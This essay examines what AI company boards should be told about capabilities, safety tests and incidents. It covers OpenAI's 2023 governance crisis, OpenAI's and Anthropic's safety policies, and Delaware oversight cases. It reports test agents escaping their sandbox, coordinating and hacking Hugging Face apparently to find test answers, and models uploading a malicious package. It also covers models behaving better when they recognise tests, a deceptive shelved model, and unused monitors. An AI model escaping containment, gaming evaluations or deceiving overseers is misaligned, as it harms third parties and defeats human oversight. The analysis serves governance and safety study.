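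Altman might also have made an honest mistake, hearing a qualified answer from Kwon as a yes and passing it on as one. People use the word "misalignment" for misunderstandings as well as for lies. Peters reported that Murati also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", which fits OpenAI's view that the crisis was about how Altman ran the company rather than about safety.

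The usual rule that officers report to their superiors was little help to Murati, because her complaint was about Altman, her own superior. She reportedly took her complaints about his management to him as well as to the board, and a section of Sutskever's memo alleged "subtle retaliation" for her feedback. Much of the material reached the outside directors through Sutskever, who happened to be both an executive and a director, and they might not have seen it without him.

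Sutskever was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, which makes his own complaint harder to classify. When Altman told him one thing about running the company and told Pachocki another, he was probably speaking to Sutskever as chief scientist. Bosses fairly often make inconsistent promises to colleagues, sometimes because they have changed their minds or want to avoid an argument. Altman's conduct would count as a lack of candor to the board only if he also misled Sutskever about something Sutskever had to decide as a director.

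### Silence about ChatGPT and India

The complaint about ChatGPT's launch is that Altman didn't tell the directors about it. Nobody has accused him of telling them anything false about it, so the complaint depends on whether he had a duty to volunteer the information, which is disputed. Barclift would probably say that a board with a safety mandate cannot oversee a company whose major releases it reads about online. O'Hare would ask what personal interest Altman was serving by keeping quiet, and there is no obvious answer.

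The launch of ChatGPT also looked less important at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI already sold access to similar models and presented ChatGPT as a free research preview. Few people expected ChatGPT to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. Altman could therefore argue that launching it was a minor product decision. The counterargument is that the board's mission covered all of humanity, and offering the general public a capable chatbot was a new kind of release even if the model behind it was not new.

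Toner also testified that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", which suggests the problem was long-standing. Her testimony could also help Altman, because an agent's duty to report depends partly on the principal's known wishes. Altman could say he had no reason to think the directors wanted to hear more if they had accepted hearing little for years, but his silence would be much harder to excuse if they had repeatedly asked to know about releases.

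The Indian test is a stronger example of silence about a material fact. Directors who relied on joint safety reviews would want to know that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had used an unreleased model without waiting for one, because this showed that the safeguard could fail, even if nobody was harmed. Under the *McDonald's* ruling, Altman would have had to report the lapse as a red flag unless he did not know about it or honestly believed that Microsoft had permission.

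### A pattern rather than an incident

The former directors based their decision on several problems rather than any single incident. McCauley testified that the board's "buckets of concerns" included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and that there had been "repeated crisis events". She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

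Toner said in 2024 that the directors took so long to act because Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for every problem they raised, and any one of those explanations might have been true. After several years, she and the others found that they could not believe what he told them, which she called "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board".

This is a reasonable way to decide whether to keep a chief executive, but a poor way to prove a breach of duty. A court would take each statement separately and ask whether it was false, whether Altman knew it was false, and whether it was material. On the public evidence, few of the allegations would clearly pass all three tests. But directors don't need to prove a breach before they dismiss someone, and they have to decide both whether the last report was accurate and how much to rely on the next one. If they think one in five of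 the chief executive's assurances is wrong but can't tell which, they have to check every one.

OpenAI's outside directors were badly placed to check what Altman told them. According to TBPN Digest, McCauley and Toner felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge the risks of GPT models, and the board spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add. The digest also reports that Altman and Brockman blocked candidates the others wanted. If so, the directors who relied most on Altman's word could not get a colleague who would have helped them check it.

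### The case against the board

The directors handled the dismissal so poorly that many people stopped asking whether they had been right. Their announcement described a "deliberative review process", but Sutskever, who took part in it, later testified that it was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people named in his memo. WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to its concerns.

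Giving Altman a chance to respond would have been risky. Sutskever expected him to use any warning to stop the process, and later events suggest he could have. But the directors could have interviewed Kwon about the legal advice, compared the safety committee's records with the minutes, and written down what they found. They could have done most of this quietly, and it would have given them something to show employees afterwards.

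The board's failure to explain itself did even more damage. Employees and investors had to choose between a successful chief executive and an accusation with no details. The directors may have said so little because publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and could have led to a defamation suit. That might justify withholding the screenshots, but the directors could still have described one incident in general terms.

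OpenAI's lawyers also asked Sutskever about the directors' motives. He recalled that over the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He did not know which side had proposed it. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger. He was very unhappy about the idea himself, and the talks ended quickly. He also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with the mission.

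A charity's director can defend that remark, since a charity exists for its mission and not its own survival, but it was a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake. Both episodes came after the vote, so neither is good evidence about whether Altman had misled the board. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal but strongly opposed the merger.

### Altman's return

The dismissal lasted a few days. Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Over the weekend, the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Most employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever changed sides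 and signed it too.

Altman testified that he agreed to return only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". On November 21 the two sides reached a deal. McCauley and Toner left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

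### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023 to examine the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", so the directors had not made up the complaint about candor to cover another motive. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

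But the firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Supporters of Altman can reasonably argue that lawyers who had found a clear, deliberate lie to the board about safety would have used stronger words. The new board also endorsed him unanimously after seeing the findings. Its members included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman four months earlier and knew the original evidence as well as anyone.

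However, very little conduct *mandates* removal. A board can keep a chief executive who has misled it, for example because it thinks losing him would do more harm, and by then OpenAI's directors had seen what happened when they tried to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale could have found that he had misled the board several times and still truthfully written that his conduct did not mandate removal. The summary does not state whether he was candid.

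WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security". That finding and the allegations about safety approvals, India and GPT-4 Turbo can both be true. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, and may have dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them about anything, including safety reviews. If a board with a safety mandate cannot trust those reports, it has a safety problem even when every product on the market is harmless.

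The summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust, and no fuller account is public. OODA Loop reported at the time that OpenAI had not published the investigation report, which implies that one existed. But according to Tech Brew, which summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker* in 2026, the lawyers never produced a written report. OpenAI's description mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times", which is consistent with an oral report.

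Lawyers often report orally on sensitive investigations because an opponent in a later lawsuit may be able to obtain a written report, and OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits. But without a written report, later directors cannot easily check what the investigators found, even though they have a right to see the company's records. Zico Kolter, who now chairs the SSC, joined the board five months after the review ended. If Tech Brew is right, he would have had to ask someone who attended the briefings what WilmerHale had concluded about Altman's candor.

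## What should a board be told about capabilities and safeguards?

OpenAI's former directors complained mainly that they could not believe what Sam Altman told them. But honest executives can also leave a board badly informed if nobody has settled what it should hear and when. Suppose a company starts training a model in January and plans to release it in June. A safety committee that first hears about the model in late May can still delay the release, but it is too late to change how the company trained the model or to decide whether engineers should start using it in April.

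OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety policies that partly settle what a board should be told. The policies mainly cover tests and safeguards, but they also set out who receives which findings. They may carry some legal weight inside the company. A board that approves a policy listing certain reports has told its officers that it wants those reports, which counts under section 8.11 of the *Restatement*.

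### What the companies promise to report

Both companies use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a panel of employees called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide whether to release the model. The SSC can review the leaders' decisions and ask them for reports, so the SSC apparently gets the group's conclusions through the executives responsible for the launch. The framework predates the restructuring and, as Not For Private Gain points out, still describes a single organisation and leaves out the SSC's power to stop a release.

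In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. It applies mostly to models the company has released. It mentions the SSC only once, as a body to which staff present material changes to the framework itself, but gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary explicit oversight of serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach, but California can penalise the company for breaking the newer one, which gives the SSC almost no role in decisions about particular models.

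Anthropic promises its board more. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, staff write a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They must then "promptly" send their decisions, the report and colleagues' criticisms of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards, which is far more than the charter's notice rights are known to cover.

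Timing is the weak point, because executives normally inform the directors and trustees after deciding. The one exception is when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. But the executives write that case, and if they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the argument about competitors, so no vote is required.

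The reports also come out at regular intervals rather than with each model release. If Anthropic issued one in January and the next in July, directors would have only the January report when a model was released in June. The company has promised to publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not require executives to show it to the board first.

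### Early signs that a threshold is near

In February, with the model only partly trained, engineers might notice that its scores on hacking tests are rising quickly. A safety committee would want to know when the model is likely to reach the next threshold, which safeguards it will then need and whether they will be ready. Safeguards can take months to build, so a committee told in February can ask for more staff or a slower schedule. If it isn't told until May, it has little choice except to delay the launch.

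OpenAI ran into this problem with Astra, an unreleased model. In August 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Astra might have "critical" ability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework calls for OpenAI to stop further development at that level, and OpenAI had intended to write safeguards for critical models before any model reached it. It had not done so. It paused some training and testing, promised new safeguards and a revised framework, and restarted its largest training run on August 28, ten days after the announcement. By September it had designated Astra critical but had not revised the framework.

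OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a preliminary finding and telling the public. But the SSC would have needed to know which of the new safeguards were working on August 28 and who had judged them sufficient. It would also have needed to know what standard that person or group had used, because the framework did not contain one. Not For Private Gain's account of the restart mentions no decision by the committee.

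Some training choices affect safeguards much later. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. Whether or not the rumour is true, a committee would need to hear about such a trade-off early, because reversing it just before release could mean retraining the model.

### Anthropic's factor of two

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July policy, the company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, it would have to become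 81 times as effective.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the report's private version. In that version, the company's best estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

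METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97. By Brinsa's account, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

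The public report therefore understated how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, mainly by sounding too sure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR's own estimate of the pace in October was about double the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, there is no practical difference between 1.97 and 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate as a best estimate, but many readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic had measured a gap.

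This is not good evidence that Anthropic's executives misled their board. The policy requires them to send directors the underlying report and to share an unredacted version with at least 200 employees, so the directors presumably saw the franker wording. But the episode shows how easily an important caveat can disappear when a company condenses a long document into a short statement, and the same can happen when staff turn a 186-page risk report into a board paper.

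A board also needs to know what follows from crossing the threshold. At Anthropic, a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and the company must get a full outside review of any risk report it has significantly redacted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research centre GovAI, called the threshold "a very high bar". Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by early November Anthropic was warning investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

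In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A majority of a company's directors must sign such a filing, so the board had presumably discussed the question by then.

The directors should also have known how much of the earlier assessment was opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it then had for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Its tests had become too easy for its best models, so the conclusion rested largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cited research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. A director told only that the model was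 below the threshold could mistake that for a measured result, and would rely on it less after learning how it was reached.

### Use inside the company

In April the company's engineers start using the finished model. It may already be writing the company's code and running its experiments, often with access that no customer would get. A committee that only approves releases may still think it has nothing to decide, because no customer has the model yet.

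The committee should be told about a model before the company starts using it internally. It needs to know which systems the model can reach, who or what monitors it, and which tests the company has not finished. If internal use starts in April and the committee first considers the model in June, engineers will have used it for two months under safeguards that no director has examined. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal use, but the newer framework does so only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

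Anthropic reports more about such models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the company's August risk report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, and a model can do a lot of work in a month. Directors could reasonably ask for a short notice on the first day of internal use and the full analysis later.

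### Test results and gaps in safeguards

In May the company finishes most of its tests. The committee needs both the favourable and unfavourable results, and it should know about any tests that staff dropped or changed after seeing how the model did. Otherwise an executive could give the committee accurate results that make the model look safer than it is.

The committee also needs to know how hard the testers tried. If a model breaks into a test computer in 10% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A paper that gives only the 10% figure would greatly understate the danger in practice. OpenAI recognises the problem in its newer framework, which treats the ability a model shows in one round of testing as a minimum. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques,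 such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous content. It lowered its past assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Directors who relied on the classifier during those months had less protection than they thought.

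An executive can't report a gap that nobody has found, but can tell the board when someone last checked a safeguard and how long a failure might go unnoticed. A director who learned that a year could pass between checks would probably ask for more frequent ones. Once staff find a gap, the board needs to know which earlier decisions depended on the safeguard.

The newer framework already requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. It doesn't require OpenAI to send this document to the SSC, but the SSC should get it before voting, because members would then know which later events should make them reconsider.

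### Tests that a model may recognise as tests

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its argument that the risk from misaligned models is low, and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that testers run the June model through 1,000 scenarios in which it could deceive its users, and it does so in ten. An executive could honestly report a deception rate of 1%. But suppose the model says in 800 of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and deceives users in only two of those. It deceives them in eight of the other 200, so its deception rate is 0.25% when it says it might be in a test and 4% when it does not. The 4% figure may be a better guide to its behaviour after release, when most situations will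 be real.

The 4% rate may also be a poor guide. The 200 scenarios could have differed in other ways, perhaps by making deception more tempting. The model might also have suspected a test without saying so, in which case even 4% could be too low. An executive who waits until the staff are certain might never report anything, so a candid paper would give the committee both rates, the staff's view of which is the better predictor, and what evidence would change their minds.

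OpenAI's newer framework has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, and a model reaches the second if it can reliably evade detection by a variety of testing methods. But a model with that ability might hide it from the testers, so a clean test result is likely to become less reassuring as models improve.

AI systems also increasingly do the research behind risk assessments. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's argument about misalignment. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable models consider whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence. A board can't consider that possibility unless someone tells it which evidence came from AI and how people checked it.

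Outside reviewers, like directors, may see only what the company gives them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They could criticise the report's reasoning but could not look for test results it left out. Executives who tell directors that outside experts have reviewed a model should also say what those experts could see.

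Even when executives report candidly, the board must decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had. In August, Anthropic went by its best estimate and told the public that it had not reached a factor of two, although its private report called it plausible that it had. A board should choose between these approaches before the results come in, when nobody knows which one would delay the launch.

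### Dissent and deadlines

Anthropic's published rules on dissent are better. The board and the trust receive colleagues' criticisms along with the risk report, although the policy doesn't say whether executives may summarise the criticisms. Employees can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports, substantiated or not. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, so that the officer cannot be the only person to read it.

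These reporting channels are for breaches of the policy. A researcher who thinks the company followed every rule but still reached the wrong conclusion has to rely on executives to pass on the criticism. OpenAI's newer framework doesn't require anyone to tell the SSC about disagreements within the Safety Advisory Group. The simplest remedy at either company would be for the committee to hear directly from the most senior person who disagrees. It could also speak to safety leaders who resign. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. He may have had unrelated reasons for leaving, but a director could have asked him.

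The SSC must ignore what a delay would cost in sales, but it can consider how a launch date may have affected testing. If the company promised the model to a large customer for June 15 and the last tests ended on June 12, staff had three days to fix whatever they found, which is evidence about the quality of the testing. The published policies do not require executives to report such dates, although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must check major contracts for consistency with its policy.

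### The decision to release

Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony is the best public evidence of how the SSC makes these decisions. He testified that the committee delayed models more often by asking questions before a final review than by formally requesting a delay, which it did twice.

This suggests that the committee reads its papers carefully, and also that the papers often lack something its members consider necessary. The executives may not be at fault, since a professor of machine learning will probably have questions about any set of results. But if members keep asking for the same kinds of data, the executives know that the committee wants it and should include it next time without being asked. Kolter testified before OpenAI designated Astra as critical, so his testimony is not evidence of how the committee handled that model.

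OpenAI has also held back a model because of poor results. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. This is good evidence that unfavourable results can reach someone with the power to act on them, even close to a launch.

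Executives should tell the safety committee about a model even if they shelve it themselves, because the company will probably build its next model with many of the same methods. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To judge it, the SSC would have needed results for Astra and the shelved model on the same tests, and an explanation of what OpenAI had changed. If Astra did better, the committee would also have needed to know whether it was less deceptive or only better at recognising the tests.

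## What should a board be told about safety incidents, and how soon?

A safety committee receives test results on a schedule, usually because the company wants to release a model, but incidents can happen at any time. Employees often see them before anyone understands them, so telling directors in time depends on rules the company set beforehand about who must report what. Delaware's courts have examined such rules, or the lack of them, at companies that sold medical care, ice cream and aircraft.

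### Caremark, Blue Bell and Boeing

In the mid-1990s Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery thought the case was weak and approved a settlement that paid the company nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that gives them the information they need to supervise the company. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty of oversight in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

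Judges usually dismissed such claims by stockholders until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria bacteria had contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. Managers had seen repeated positive tests for listeria over the previous two years, but according to the complaint, those results never reached the directors. No board committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to brief the board about it, and it was not a regular item on the board's agenda. Managers did tell the board good news, such as a favourable sanitation audit.

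The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the directors should at least have tried to monitor it. The company argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this was evidence of what managers did and didn't show that the board had tried to monitor food safety.

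Boeing had many more internal safety processes than Blue Bell. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In the *Boeing* ruling of 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery described a company that had internal safety reviews and employees who had raised concerns, but no process for reporting either to the board. The audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and directors heard about safety when the chief executive chose to mention it. The board held its first call about the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. Zurn held that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, namely that the directors had no system for overseeing safety before that crash and that they then treated it as a public relations problem rather than a warning.

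Both rulings were about directors and came before any trial. But in each company the officers had the warning signs and no obligation to pass them on. An officer in that position today could not simply answer that the board never asked, because the *McDonald's* ruling makes reporting red flags part of the officer's own duty.

Courts have been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight when the company has not broken the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The committee responsible for cybersecurity had not briefed the full board on the subject for more than two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith, partly because the stockholders had not shown that the company had violated any law.

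An AI company could argue that a model's escape from a test is likewise a business risk. That argument would be easier to make about a near miss that stayed within the company's own systems than about a model that had broken into someone else's computers, which is often a crime when a person does it. A court might also expect more of a board that exists partly to prevent such escapes, but no Delaware court appears to have considered the point.

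### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

Before OpenAI releases its models, it tests how well they can hack. In the summer of 2026 it was running these tests on agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. They found ways to get both, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to the test.

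About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on the company's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and a shorter account the company published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

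| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server | Apparently nobody |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which sees messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to a hacking test whose agents are using the server to pass messages | The responders; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
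| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the server, and responders find that agents had gained administrator access | The responders and the leaders in charge of incident response, but those leaders don't know about the messages |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Presumably the same leaders |
| July 8–13 | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in; OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data | Nobody has connected the break-in with OpenAI's models |
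| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the break-in to its own agents | Security staff, then executives |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | Everyone |

Nothing public shows whether the SSC knew before July 21. The first sign of its involvement is a July 24 statement, quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), that OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The technical report describes regular updates to executive leadership during the response and mentions the SSC's general oversight role, but does not say when anyone told the committee.

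### Where the warnings stopped

The team that saw the messages in May also saw agents using the internet when they should not have been able to. Nobody grasped what the messages meant, which is understandable. Forbidden internet access is easier to interpret, because it means a barrier has failed.

By June 27 at least two groups of employees had seen the messages, but eight days later the leaders handling the server crash did not know the messages existed. The information had not reached them from on-call staff, and the SSC was several steps further away, in a separate legal entity. If each layer of management has to recognise a warning before passing it on, one mistaken judgement near the bottom is enough to keep it from the directors.

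The SSC, OpenAI's safety committee, could have helped most by discussing whether to restart the tests. Responders knew on July 5 that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. It is still not public whether the SSC had been told about the incident by then. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet early the next day.

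If a committee had been told on July 6, it might have asked who was now watching the agents' reasoning. No one was. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the directors might not have asked. The security team had found and fixed a flaw, and part-time directors could reasonably have taken that as good news.

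Two employees had warned top executives more directly, in emails sent months earlier, according to a *New York Times* report that The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees feared that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions. Other staff said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

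If that account is right, the emails are more serious legally than the missed signals in May and June. The on-call staff made a judgement about an event they only partly understood, whereas the executives had a specific warning about a safeguard and cited the launch date as their reason for going ahead. The mission-only rule would have barred OpenAI's directors from giving the same answer to protect sales. If the executives sincerely thought the risk was small, they probably did not breach the duty of oversight, but the SSC would still have wanted to see both the warning and the reply.

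OpenAI accepts less blame in its technical report than in its shorter account. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says that they "should have". The difference matters to a director because only "should have" implies that somebody made a mistake.

### The dates of the outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to analyse what its agents had done. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period left out the sighting in May, the advice of June 27 and the response to the server crash.

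Concentrating on that week made sense because the two groups were studying the agents' behaviour and most of the attack took place then. But directors could not learn from the review whether employees had handled the earlier warnings well. OpenAI covered those warnings in its own report and said there that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

Two senators objected to limits on the outside work. In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal was concerned that OpenAI had restricted an independent audit and that the agents had done more than the company had acknowledged. Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI to provide, by October 1, internal communications about its leaders' decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

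A safety committee that oversees a review should choose the period it covers, or at least approve it, because the executives whose decisions may be in question have an interest in when that period starts. Whether the SSC approved July 7 as the starting date is not public.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic also found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and had added a fourth by September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

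Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's incident was more serious, because its agents had escaped a closed environment and coordinated an attack that lasted for days.

Anthropic's case is in one respect harder for a board than OpenAI's, because it appears that nobody recognised the break-ins until the company went looking for them. At OpenAI, employees saw warnings but did not pass them on far enough. A reporting deadline is useless for an incident no one has discovered, so directors also need to know which tests the staff have searched for undetected incidents and which they haven't.

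Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found nine days after OpenAI's announcement. No public account appears to show when the company told its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How 5,300 dismissals became 230

Anthropic's total rose only from three to four in about six weeks, but a first count can be wrong by much more. Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not authorised. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed about 230 people for this. The directors learned the fuller figure, about 5,300, only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

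The bank's independent directors described this in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The smaller number covered only some of the cases, so directors who took it for the total could reasonably think the bank had a limited problem and was dealing with it. The report also found that the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, had resisted scrutiny and played down the problem when reporting on it. The directors had reason to blame managers rather than themselves, but they conceded that they should have acted sooner to centralise the bank's control of risk.

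Accurate but incomplete incident counts can mislead a board. If a security team counts break-ins, a research team counts strange behaviour in training, and neither sees the other's list, each can give the directors a number far below the total. OpenAI has acknowledged that misbehaviour by agents does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident.

A count therefore has to come with its definition, the period it covers and the number of tests staff have examined. Suppose a company reports two escapes one quarter and four the next. The rate has doubled if the company ran 1,000 tests in each quarter, but it has halved if the company ran 1,000 tests in the first and 4,000 in the second. If staff examined the records of only 500 of those 4,000 tests, the directors know little about the rate.

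The definition can also inflate the incident count. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If some of those cases were trivial, directors would need them sorted by severity. But a director who had heard only about the Hugging Face incident would have thought it was a freak event, and even 80 minor cases would show that it wasn't.

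### The state's deadline

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither deadline requires anyone to tell the company's board.

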